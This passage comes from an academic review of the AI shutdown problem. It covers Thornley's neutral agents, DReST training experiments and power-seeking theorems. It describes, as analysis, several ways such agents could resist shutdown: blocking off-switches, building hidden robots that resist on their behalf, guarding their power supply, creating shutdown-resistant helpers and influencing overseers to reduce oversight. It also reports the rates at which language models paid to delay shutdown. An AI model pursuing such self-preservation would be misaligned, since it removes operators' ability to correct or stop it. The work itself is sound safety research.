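Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't require the agent to make the contract itself. Even if the agent doesn't look ahead, a designer or training process could give it the preferences that do best over many trades. Missed gains could then change the agent's preferences even if the agent never noticed them. Thornley accepts that this is possible and that training might make it hard to avoid.

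He argues that completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent helps only if some trades are more common than others. Suppose the agent has to choose between A and B, which it can't compare. Half the time, choosing B would later let it trade up to an improved A, so choosing A is a mistake. The other half of the time, choosing A would later let it trade up to an improved B, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the first case comes up 60 percent of the time, always choosing B cuts the chance of a mistake to 0.4. To do better, the agent has to look ahead, and if it does, it can avoid these mistakes without completing its preferences.

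Real training is unlikely to balance its trades so evenly. One commenter adds that a simple tie-breaking rule may be enough to turn an agent with gaps into one with complete preferences, so developers would have to avoid giving the agent such a rule and ensure that it never acquired one. Thornley answers that developers are themselves looking ahead on the agent's behalf and can aim for incomplete preferences. Neither the contract argument nor Petersen's theorems cover how training affects an agent's gaps, so both the worry and Thornley's answer remain conjectures.

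Developers have some control over this, because they choose which trades the agent faces in training. If the agent faces only same-length lotteries after deployment, as Thornley expects, and satisfies Neutrality+, nobody can offer it the kind of choice these money pumps require.

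## Situations in which neutral agents still interfere or act recklessly

An agent that keeps its preferential gaps can still cause trouble. Thornley's proof that neutral agents never resist shutdown applies only where resisting shutdown is costly (ReSIC). He describes several situations where this condition fails, and others where the agent allows shutdown but behaves badly first.

### Blocking the button by accident

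In the Paperclip Factory example, a neutral agent cares only about paperclips. It builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. ReSIC fails because a factory anywhere else would make fewer paperclips.

Thornley replies that the agent isn't trying to block the button and would leave it alone if it were somewhere else. Developers can install several independent off-switches, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance. If a factory had a one in a hundred chance of covering each of five switches, the chance of it covering all five would be one in ten billion.

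This is a good answer for a single factory, but an agent that builds over most of the land will cover most of the switches. The agent also has no reason to clear a blocked switch if moving the factory takes time. It may defend the factory, because it will make fewer paperclips if people demolish the factory to reach a switch and the agent then keeps running for a while. People therefore need a switch they can reach without damaging anything the agent values.

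### Survival as evidence of power

In Evidence of Power, the same kind of agent knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists and survives, it will take this as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects to make many more paperclips in that case.

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes at timestep 2 | Paperclips if shutdown comes at timestep 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) |
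| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 10 (probability 0.9) |

The agent does better by allowing shutdown if shutdown comes early, and by resisting if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley concludes that the agent may resist. If a paperclip counts equally at both trajectory lengths, Neutrality+ favors resisting by 10 to 4, so the agent resists every time.

Thornley gives four reasons not to worry much. First, surviving after allowing shutdown would also be good news for the agent, because it suggests that people will let it pursue its goals. He expects agents to be less sure of this than of their own power, so evidence about people should usually matter more. But if people have already decided to shut the agent down, its survival may only mean that the switch failed.

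His second reason is that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a thorough one, so an agent that resists will use very few resources and almost certainly fail. In his example, a feeble attempt raises the chance of later shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

This holds in some cases but not all. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be strong, and able to make 10 paperclips at the second timestep, or weak, and able to make 2. It can resist in three ways that take the same resources:

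| Method | Chance of success if strong | Chance of success if weak | Overall chance of success | Paperclips expected after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| Feeble | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 9.92 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 9.99 |

A neutral agent prefers the feeble method to the ordinary one, as Thornley expects, but it prefers the expert method to both. Its preference depends on how much more often a method works for a strong agent than for a weak one, and a method can do well on this measure and still be likely to work.

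The third reason is stronger. As the agent learns how powerful it is, its survival gives it less new information. If it already knew that it could make 10 paperclips at the second timestep, it would make 11 if it allowed shutdown and survived, but only 10 if it resisted, so ReSIC would hold again.

Finally, people can make resistance worse for the agent by training it to dislike resisting, or by threatening to stop trading with it if it resists. Thornley points out that even a weak aversion would make ReSIC true in more situations. In the first table, though, the aversion would have to be worth at least 7 paperclips to restore ReSIC.

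### Managing the news

Like an agent with utility indifference, a neutral agent can also gain by managing the news.

In Build Robot, an agent that makes money for its user earns $1 at each of the first two timesteps. A coin toss at the first timestep determines what happens later. After heads, the agent earns nothing at timestep 3 and shuts down at timestep 4. After tails, people will probably shut it down at timestep 3, but if they don't, it earns another $3 and shuts down at timestep 4. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails. (Thornley swaps heads and tails partway through, but this doesn't affect the numbers.)

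| Action | Tails, early shutdown ($2) | Heads, later shutdown ($2) | Tails, later shutdown ($5) | Average if shutdown is later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Interfere | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Build Robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

If shutdown comes late, the agent makes an average of (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50 without the robot and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 = $3.33 with it. If shutdown comes early, the agent makes $2 either way. Building the robot is better at one length and no worse at the other, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The robot doesn't affect the coin, but it raises the average by making tails more common among the longer lives.

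The agent has to act before the toss. Suppose it has already seen tails and one more timestep has passed. If it leaves the button alone, it will earn $1 from then on if shutdown comes early and $4 if it comes late. If resisting costs $1, these totals fall to $0 and $3. Allowing shutdown is better whether it comes early or late, so the agent allows it. It can manage the news only through a conditional precommitment that binds it or a robot it controls to do something the agent won't want to do when the time comes.

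#### Why this violates Independence

Thornley uses a similar reversal to prove that neutral agents violate Independence. He compares three lotteries, which give these totals:

| Lottery | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1 (probability 0.8) | $6 (probability 0.2) |
| Y | $1 (probability 0.2) | $5 (probability 0.8) |
| Z | none | $1 (probability 1) |

A neutral agent prefers X to Y, because they are equal if life is short and X is better if life is long. Now mix each of them half and half with Z. A short life is still worth $1 either way, but the average for a long life is

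- (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6 = 1.83 with X, and
- (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9 = 2.78 with Y.

The agent now prefers the mixture with Y, which violates Independence.

X is like allowing shutdown after good news, Y is like resisting shutdown after good news, and Z is like getting bad news. Before the news arrives, the agent wants to commit to Y, but after good news it wants X. If it didn't foresee this change, it might pay ten cents to commit to Y and another ten cents to get out of the commitment, leaving it worse off than if it had done nothing.

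Gustafsson's book also contains money pumps against agents that violate Independence. Thornley worries that an agent might avoid these money pumps by changing its preferences so that it prefers Y to X. It would then resist shutdown whenever the choice took this form. He answers this worry in much the same way as the worry about news management.

#### How much protection the costs give

His first answer is that precommitments use up resources. If the robot costs $1 and a dollar counts equally at both lengths, a neutral+ agent won't build it, because not interfering is worth 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 and building is worth 1 + 2.33 = 3.33. But it would build the robot for anything less than about 42 cents, and if the prize after tails were $300 instead of $3, it would pay almost $42. So developers can't choose a cost that is high enough whatever is at stake.

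Thornley also argues that the cheapest precommitment will probably be easy to see. Suppose the agent can build the robot secretly for $1, with a 0.01 chance of immediate shutdown, or openly for 50 cents, with a 0.99 chance. A neutral agent must build it openly, because the agent gives no weight to the higher chance of immediate shutdown. People can then notice the robot and shut the agent down.

This works only if secrecy takes extra effort, and a few lines of code in a file that nobody reads could be secret without it. It also depends on how people respond. If they dismantle the robot but leave the agent running, the agent loses the benefit of the robot and has a reason to hide the next one. The agent has no such reason if they respond by shutting it down.

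His last answer is that the agent will probably make a fairly harmless precommitment to shut itself down immediately unless the news is extremely good. For example, suppose the agent in Build Robot first arranges to shut down early 99 percent of the time after heads, which raises its average in the longer lives from $2.50 to $4.86. Adding the robot that resists after tails would raise this only to $4.96, so even a small cost could make the robot not worth building. Such an agent would seldom resist shutdown, but it would often switch itself off when its user wanted it to keep working.

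### Taking risks with shutdown

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In Work or Steal, Thornley's money-making agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it is still running at the next timestep, it will make another $100 either way, but people are much more likely to shut it down if it steals.

| Action | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 2 | Total if shutdown comes at timestep 3 | Expected total |
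|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (probability 0.01) | $101 (probability 0.99) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (probability 0.99) | $102 (probability 0.01) | $3 |

The agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more no matter when shutdown comes, even though it loses the user $97 on average. If the later payoff is V dollars instead of $100, the expected loss is 0.98V − 1 dollars. The agent still steals when V is $1 million and the expected loss is $979,999, so there is no upper limit on the expected loss as V grows.

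Thorstad compares neutral agents to someone who doesn't pay taxes because they will have more money that way, whether or not they go to jail. The comparison fails because a neutral agent has no preference about how long it runs. But the user does care how long the agent runs, and would much rather have $101 and a working agent than $2 and one that has been shut down.

Thorstad gives another example in which the loss has no limit. An agent chooses at random between a short game and a longer one, however many coins the longer game offers. This agent still plays the longer game some of the time, whereas the agent in Work or Steal almost always loses the later payoff.

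Thornley accepts that this is a disadvantage, but replies that any agent not fully aligned with people will sometimes make choices they dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down. Developers can then retrain it to care about obeying the law. If this lowers the value of stealing from 2 to 0, working is better at both lengths, so the agent chooses to work.

A penalty that isn't shutdown can also deter the agent. A $5 fine would make stealing worse than working at both lengths.

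Retraining is a good solution for harms that people notice and can repair. Thornley is too optimistic in thinking that repeated retraining could eliminate all the bad effects of recklessness. Some harm may be irreversible by the time anyone presses the button, and developers may have to discover each kind of bad behaviour by watching the agent do it.

### Agents that neutral agents create

An agent that wants more paperclips may create other agents to help. Thornley argues that the easiest way to do this is to copy itself, and that exact copies will also be neutral. To create a capable agent that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process, and would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. People could also watch for attempts to create such agents more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

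But the agent may not need to train anything. It could hire or start an existing agent of another kind, or write a simple program that resists shutdown, like the robot in Build Robot. Neutrality can give it a reason to prefer such a helper.

Suppose a helper will make 10 paperclips at the second timestep if it is still running. An obedient helper has a 0.5 chance of still running then, because people may switch it off, while one that resists shutdown has a 0.9 chance. The choice of helper doesn't affect when the original agent shuts down. If the agent shuts down early, both helpers are worth the same to it. If it shuts down late, the obedient helper is worth 5 paperclips and the resistant one is worth 9. If both helpers take the same resources, Neutrality requires the agent to choose the resistant one.

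A neutral agent can still create a helper that resists shutdown, because it is neutral about the length of its own life, not the helper's. Thornley's point about copying suggests the problem is less likely, but the proof of Neutrality doesn't rule it out. Hudson instead makes obedient successors part of the agent's goal. People could partly remedy the problem by always shutting down an agent and its helpers together, since a resistant helper would then bring no extra benefit during the agent's own life.

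### Very small chances of surviving

Hudson objects that agents like Thornley's can perform worse and may not be corrigible, because they treat even a very small probability of continuing after a shutdown command as a certainty.

The definition of Neutrality+ partly supports this, because it leaves out how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose people are about to shut down an agent, and it has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving whatever it does. It can either hand over its work, which is worth 1 if it shuts down now and 0 otherwise, or start a project, which is worth 3 if it survives and 0 otherwise. If both lengths are valued on equal scales, the agent starts the project because 3 is greater than 1, even though the project is almost certain to be worth nothing. If the chance of survival were exactly zero, only immediate shutdown would count, and the agent would hand over its work.

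But the agent doesn't treat survival as guaranteed, since it also counts the case where it shuts down now. If handing over were worth 4 instead of 1, it would hand over. The agent gives each case a fixed weight, which developers choose when they set the scales. Hudson's description is nearly accurate only if they give long lives almost all the weight.

The objection is stronger against the agent's performance than against its corrigibility. An agent that gives too much weight to a long life will prepare for a future that probably won't come, but that weight alone gives it no reason to make that future more likely. If resisting shutdown would leave the agent worse off at each possible length of its life, it still allows shutdown. But in cases like Evidence of Power, a tiny chance of surviving with great power could lead the agent to resist. Such an attempt would almost always fail, though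 it could still do damage.

### What counts as shutdown

If neutral agents don't sacrifice anything to avoid an early shutdown, they might not sacrifice anything to avoid being hit by a car either. Thornley answers this worry with Cross or Wait, an example in which a robot collects rubbish beside a busy road. If the robot crosses immediately, it has a 0.5 chance of earning 1 at each of the first four timesteps and a 0.5 chance of being wrecked and earning nothing. If it waits, it is certain to earn 0 at the first timestep and 1 at each of the next three. The shutdown signal will come at timestep 5 whatever the robot does.

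Crossing has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 and waiting has a value of 3, so the robot waits. A life's length depends on when the robot receives the shutdown signal, not on when it stops working. The life in which a car wrecks the robot is therefore as long as the others, so the robot can prefer to avoid it. Never receiving the signal counts as another possible length.

The answer depends on this definition of when a life ends. Suppose instead that a life ended when the robot stopped working, and that waiting, like crossing, carried a risk of an accident, though a tiny one. Crossing would be worth 4 and waiting 3 if the robot survived, and both would be worth nothing if it didn't. Neutrality would then require the robot to cross.

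The same thing can happen under Thornley's definition if operators usually send the shutdown signal to a damaged robot. An accident would then lead to an early shutdown, and the robot would have no reason to avoid the accident. To keep the robot careful, operators would have to make sure that damage didn't affect the timing of the signal.

Because shutdown is defined as a signal, an agent whose power is cut without that signal counts as damaged rather than shut down, and it may use resources to prevent this. It could guard its power supply for the same reason that the robot waits at the road. The independent off-switches that Thornley recommends in Paperclip Factory must therefore all send something the agent has learned to treat as the shutdown signal, or the agent may have a reason to protect itself from them.

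## Whether neutral preferences can be trained, and what they cost in performance

Everything so far about neutral agents assumes that developers can train them, but ordinary reinforcement learning works against neutrality. It gives an agent a numerical reward for its behaviour and makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Suppose an agent can earn 2 coins in a short life or 3 in a long one, and chooses the long life with probability p. Its average reward is 2(1 − p) + 3p = 2 + p, which is highest when p = 1. Training therefore teaches the agent to choose the long life every time, so by Thornley's definition it prefers the long life.

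Making the two prizes equal wouldn't solve this. Every value of p would then earn the same reward, so the agent could still choose the same length every time. Even if it did choose at random, it might only be indifferent, in which case it would stop choosing at random once one of the prizes improved.

### A reward that falls with repetition

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a different kind of reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same environment, and it can't tell which episode it is in or remember what it chose before. In episode i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

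λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1,
- N is how many times the agent has already chosen this trajectory-length in the series,
- k is the number of lengths available,
- m is the most the agent could collect in a life of this length.

An agent that used every length equally often would have chosen each one (i − 1)/k times by now. The reward shrinks for a length the agent has overused and grows for one it has underused. Dividing by m gives the best short life and the best long life the same reward before the discount, whether the long life offers 3 coins or 300. This rewards the agent for continuing to choose at random when one life starts to offer more coins, as an agent with a preferential gap would.

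In one of Thornley and colleagues' environments, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short life and a coin worth 3 in a long one. Suppose that λ = 0.9, that the agent always collects the best coin it can, and that coins don't lose value over time. If it chooses short, short and long, it gets these rewards:

| Episode | Length chosen | Earlier uses of this length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 0 | 0.9⁰ = 1 |
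| 2 | Short | 1 | 0.9^0.5 = 0.95 |
| 3 | Long | 0 | 0.9^(−1) = 1.11 |

A third short life would have earned only 0.9. If the agent had collected a coin worth 1 in the long life instead of the coin worth 3, it would have earned a third of 1.11, or about 0.37. The agent therefore still has a reason to do well at whichever length it chooses.

Over three episodes, always choosing the same length earns 2.85, and tossing a fair coin earns 3.004 on average. The difference grows with the number of episodes. Over the 64 episodes that Thornley and colleagues use, the totals are about 19 and 67.

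The agent must not remember earlier episodes. If it could count them, it could earn about 102 by choosing 32 short lives and then 32 long ones, which would be following a fixed schedule instead of choosing at random.

Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one episode, every policy that maximises the expected total reward chooses all lengths equally often and does as well as possible at each length. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy. The learning algorithm also has to be able to learn a policy that chooses at random. Standard Q-learning can't, because it estimates the value of each action and then takes the one with the highest estimate. They use REINFORCE instead, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

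### Two scores

Thornley and colleagues measure an agent's policy in two ways. The first score, which they call Neutrality, is the entropy of the trajectory-lengths:

−Σ Pr(length l) × log₂ Pr(length l).

When there are two lengths to choose from, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0, an agent that chooses one of them 80 percent of the time scores 0.72, and an agent that chooses each with 50 percent probability scores 1.

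The second score, Usefulness, compares the agent with the best policy at each length:

Σ Pr(length l) × (average coins collected at length l) / (most coins any policy could average at length l).

An agent that always takes the best coin available at its chosen length scores 1, however it chooses the length.

The Neutrality score measures whether an agent lacks a preference when it chooses between trajectories. The Neutrality condition, which forbids an agent to give anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths, needs a separate test. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown gave the two lengths probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and resisting reversed them. Both actions have an entropy of 0.47, so an agent that allows shutdown gets the same score as one that resists.

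### Results in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues trained agents in nine gridworlds, which are small grids containing coins, walls and a button that delays shutdown. The agents trained with DReST learned to be both useful and neutral by these measures. Learning to collect coins didn't take them many more episodes than it took agents trained with a conventional reward. But each agent stored what it learned in a table with separate entries for the situations it met, so the experiment could not show whether the behaviour would carry over to a new gridworld.

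Cullen and colleagues tested this by training neural networks and then placing them in gridworlds they had not seen. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five agents for each combination of algorithm and reward. The average scores in the new gridworlds were:

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, conventional | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
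| A2C, conventional | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents still chose at random in unfamiliar gridworlds, though not with equal probabilities. They also scored higher on Usefulness there than conventional agents did, by 11 percent with PPO and 17 percent with A2C. This surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from overfitting to its training environments, since the conventional agents did better in the gridworlds they had trained in.

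### Results with language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models on written choices. A typical prompt asks the model to analyse a dataset and gives it four options. Two lead to shutdown after 50,000 timesteps, with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, and two lead to shutdown after 100,000 timesteps, with an analysis scoring 9 or 7. A model that satisfies POST should choose at random between the 5 and the 9, and never choose the 3 or the 7.

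In October 2026, Cullen and colleagues replaced their earlier language-model results after finding that the order of the options had partly caused them. One earlier version reported Neutrality scores above 0.99 for two smaller models. In the new experiments, which randomize the order and have the model reason before it answers, the scores on unfamiliar kinds of task range from 0.65 to 0.88. The same models score at most 0.06 after fine-tuning with a conventional reward. Usefulness stays at 0.99 or above. The Neutrality scores slightly understate how neutral the models are, because Cullen and colleagues estimate them from eight answers per prompt, and a model that chose each option with probability one half would average only about 0.90.

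These prompts test POST. To test the Neutrality condition, Cullen and colleagues gave the models choices between lotteries, which they had not met in training. In one prompt, the model is writing a summary of a legal case:

| Action | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 3 (probability 0.65) | 9 (probability 0.35) | 5.1 |
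| Write a script that delays shutdown | 1 (probability 0.25) | 7 (probability 0.75) | 5.5 |

A model that maximised its expected score would write the script, but a neutral model never would, because the script lowers the score at both lengths. The next table gives the percentage of answers in which each model accepted a lower score at each length to delay shutdown. The last two columns come from a second set of prompts, in which delay raises the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

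| Model | Conventional reward | DReST | Conventional reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST lowers the rate in every case, even though the training included no choices like these. Cullen and colleagues take this as support for Thornley's prediction that training an agent to satisfy POST makes it more likely to satisfy Neutrality.

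A neutral agent would score zero in every column, but on the main test all four models still pay to delay shutdown at least about two-thirds of the time. gpt-oss-20b has the highest Neutrality score (0.88), yet it pays more often than Granite, which has the lowest (0.65). Thornley's proof requires both POST and ILPACS, and these models mostly don't behave as if they satisfied both. They may satisfy POST too imperfectly or lack ILPACS, and the experiment doesn't show which.

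#### Random answers or a learned lack of preference

DReST might also lower these rates by making the models more random, which would pull every rate towards 50 percent. Cullen and colleagues have good evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because DReST models distinguish good delays from bad ones better than a model answering at random would. They choose to delay shutdown in only 3 to 8 percent of answers when doing so lowers both the expected score and the score at each length, but in 95 to 100 percent when it improves the score for at least one length and lowers it for neither.

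On the small-gain prompts, Qwen also falls below 50 percent, which randomness alone can't explain. Granite falls just below 50 percent, and the other two models stay well above it. Cullen and colleagues wrote these prompts after noticing that DReST had its largest effect when the gain was small, so the prompts follow up on the first result rather than test an independent prediction. When they made Qwen's answers more random without DReST, its rate barely changed, but no setting made the answers as random as DReST did.

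### The safety tax

Thorstad argues that POST carries a high safety tax, meaning that it makes an agent safer by making it perform much worse. He objects that the Usefulness score compares an agent only with other policies at the same trajectory length. An agent can therefore get a perfect score while passing up a longer trajectory in which it could do far more.

In his gridworld, a life lasts two timesteps, or five if the agent presses a button. An agent trained in the usual way presses the button and collects both coins, whereas a DReST agent chooses at random between the two lengths. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 in the short life and V in the long one.

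| Agent | Average coins | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses | V | V/V = 1 |
| Presses half the time | (1 + V)/2 | ½ × 1/1 + ½ × V/V = 1 |

The DReST agent averages 2 coins instead of 3 if V is 3, and 51 instead of 101 if V is 101. The loss is (V − 1)/2, which has no upper limit, but with two equally likely lengths it is always less than half of what the other agent collects. With ten equally likely lengths, if only the longest offered many coins, the agent could lose almost 90 percent.

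The arithmetic is correct, and the higher Usefulness scores in Cullen and colleagues' gridworlds don't refute it. A conventional agent that always chooses the longer life can score lower on Usefulness and still collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that expected performance is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They don't use it as their measure because an agent could then get the top score only by preferring longer lives, the preference they are trying to avoid.

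#### Whether the tax applies after training

In Thorstad's gridworld, the agent chooses between trajectories, as it does in training. A deployed agent chooses between lotteries, as Thornley and colleagues point out, so the gridworld is a poor model of it. But this doesn't remove the cost Thorstad describes, and can make it larger. Suppose that V is 101, that pressing the button raises the chance of a long life from 0.01 to 0.99, and that the effort loses the agent 0.1 coins at either length. The averages are then:

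- never pressing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2
- always pressing: 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 100.9 = 99.9

A neutral agent never presses the button, so it does much worse than Thorstad's agent, which at least presses it half the time.

The tax is limited because people can decide how long the agent runs. If the user wants the 101 coins, they can press the delay button themselves or leave the agent on. An agent that also satisfies Neutrality+ can still make long-term investments if its actions don't affect when it shuts down.

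Performance therefore suffers most where a useful agent would have to arrange its own running time. For example, an agent that needs another hour to finish a report will not interrupt its work to ask for one if asking would leave the report slightly worse at every possible shutdown time. One of Cullen and colleagues' small-gain prompts has this form. The agent can delay shutdown by requesting extra computing priority, and many users would want it to do so. Developers also have to account for the harm from recklessness, as in Work or Steal.

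Thorstad is therefore right that the Usefulness score leaves out a real loss in performance, but his example doesn't show how large that loss would be in ordinary work. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure neutral agents' performance with a score that isn't relative to length.

### Capable agents with a real chance to resist

None of these experiments gives a capable agent a real opportunity to resist shutdown. The gridworld agents are too simple to understand what shutdown is. The language models only write which option they choose, with no off-switch to disable and no consequences for them afterwards. The example prompts also tell the model to consider what it "actually" wants, so it might answer differently if the same choice came up during a task.

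Cullen and colleagues ran an early test closer to the behaviour that worries people, in which a small Llama model could choose to influence a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight and raised the model's expected reward. It did so in 91 percent of cases after conventional training and in 47 percent after DReST. The model had only two options, so 47 percent is close to chance, and a shutdownable agent would need a rate close to zero.

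Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that operate computers and carry out longer tasks. They suggest that companies could add DReST to their existing training environments by giving agents clear ways to affect how long they run, such as stopping early or requesting more time. Such agents might be able to tell training episodes apart from clues such as a file left over from an earlier attempt, and could then learn to choose run lengths on a schedule instead of at random.

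Cullen and colleagues also have not yet compared POST with other conditions that developers might train, such as an aversion to resisting shutdown. Thornley's case for POST depends on its being easier to train, because a condition as hard to train as obedience would be a poor safeguard against failures to train obedience.

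## Whether the theorems describe the agents that are being built

Developers have good reason to accept the safety tax only if the agents they would otherwise build are likely to resist shutdown. Thornley's theorems don't settle this. A theorem applies only to agents that meet its conditions, so what it implies about a real agent depends on that agent's beliefs and preferences. In June 2026, Thorstad argued that people who use such theorems to predict catastrophe have not shown that future agents will meet the conditions.

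### What a shutdown request changes

People who doubt that AI could cause an existential catastrophe sometimes argue that we could switch off an agent that misbehaved. The usual reply is that it is hard to design a competent agent that would shut down on request. Thorstad asks whether Thornley's First Theorem supports this reply.

The theorem implies that an agent that prefers staying on will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, but nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask it to. He compares the agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

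A shutdown request gives an agent evidence about whether staying on is safe. Suppose an agent values shutting down at 0 and staying on at 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe. The agent puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, so staying on is worth about 9. It also believes that people would ask it to shut down in 90 percent of the cases where a catastrophe was coming and in 1 percent of the others. If they ask, the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 8 percent, and the value of staying on falls to about −73. The First Theorem still applies to this agent, but it now implies that the agent will try to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. The off-switch game relies on similar reasoning.

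The request also becomes part of the agent's trajectory. When people ask it to shut down, an agent that respects their wishes can prefer a trajectory in which it leaves the button alone to one in which it tampers with the button. An agent with this preference violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The best reply is that both points assume the agent already has some of the alignment that the shutdown problem supposes it lacks. Suppose instead that the agent cares only about paperclips, and that staying on is worth 10 to it whether or not people suffer a catastrophe. The request raises its estimate of the danger to 8 percent, as before, but staying on is still worth 10. The agent also learns that someone is more likely to press the button, which gives it more reason to interfere. And since it doesn't care about people's wishes, it can remain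 indifferent to having tampered.

Thorstad anticipates this reply. He says it assumes that agents will be badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. That assumption needs a defense, and Thornley argues only that it is hard to create agents that always do what we want. Thorstad notes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but "he will not eat me". He adds that an existential catastrophe would interfere with many goals an agent might have.

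He is right that the theorem alone can't show that a catastrophe is probable, because it contains no estimate of how much future agents will care about people. But a designer wants a shutdown button mainly for cases where alignment has failed, so it helps little to know that the button works if the agent cares enough. Many agents will give some weight to people's wishes but may still disobey when they have enough to gain. In Carey's game, the agent with the sign error ignored the human's advice while trying to help her.

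### Counting the goals that favour survival

Other theorems concern how common it is for a goal to favour avoiding shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that maximise reward, where a reward function gives each state of the environment a number.

Suppose an agent can move to room A, to room B or to a shutdown state, and then stays there for good. It receives the reward of its state at every timestep, including in the shutdown state, and wants the highest long-run average. It therefore goes wherever the reward is highest. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three states:

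| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Room A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Room A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Room B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Room B |

In either of the first two rows, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for room A sends the agent to room A, and swapping it with the reward for room B sends the agent to room B. The two possible swaps for each of the two rows give four different rows, so twice as many reward functions favour staying on as favour shutting down. With ten rooms, the ratio would be ten to one.

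Turner and colleagues prove a general version. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements lead the agent to avoid a given shutdown state as lead the agent to enter it, provided the agent can settle elsewhere. This is why they say that optimal agents "tend" to avoid shutdown. They count every rearrangement equally, but acknowledge that some may be more likely than others because designers try to choose a good reward function.

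They also conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they give no extended argument for this conjecture. An agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone, so the theorem supports only part of the argument that such agents would cause a catastrophe.

#### Agents that are not optimal

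Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't depend on agents being optimal. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man, where the player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple.

Their condition is that the agent be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can change which outcome it chooses. If each setting that leads to death can be altered in n ways that lead to survival, and no two of these alterations, even of different settings, produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The settings needn't be a reward function. For example, an agent might read a number from 1 to 6 and run into the ghost only if the number is 1.

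The argument fails for an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings. This exception helps a designer, who wants an agent that can be directed to many different tasks but responds to a shutdown command the same way in all of them. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will produce more retargetable agents. But an agent can be useful even if its response to the command isn't retargetable, as long as its work is.

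#### Whether random goals favour power

The table also shows why the number of options matters. Without room B, each reward function that favoured shutdown would have just one counterpart that favoured room A, so equal numbers of reward functions would favour each option.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a similar result for an agent with randomly chosen desires. For any two actions, such desires are equally likely to favour either one. But Gallow finds that rational agents lean towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve their desires or give them more choices later. The table illustrates the last of these tendencies. Gallow finds no bias towards the other means that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects most agents to pursue, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

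Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the idea that agents will seek power. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a finite decision tree, with a utility function drawn at random without bias towards any outcome. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, without knowing what an agent wants to do, it may be impossible to say whether a laboratory or a large bank account gives it more power.

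Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as it could in any other position. An agent with modest abilities cannot reach a position of such power, so what it does depends much more on its goals.

### From random goals to trained agents

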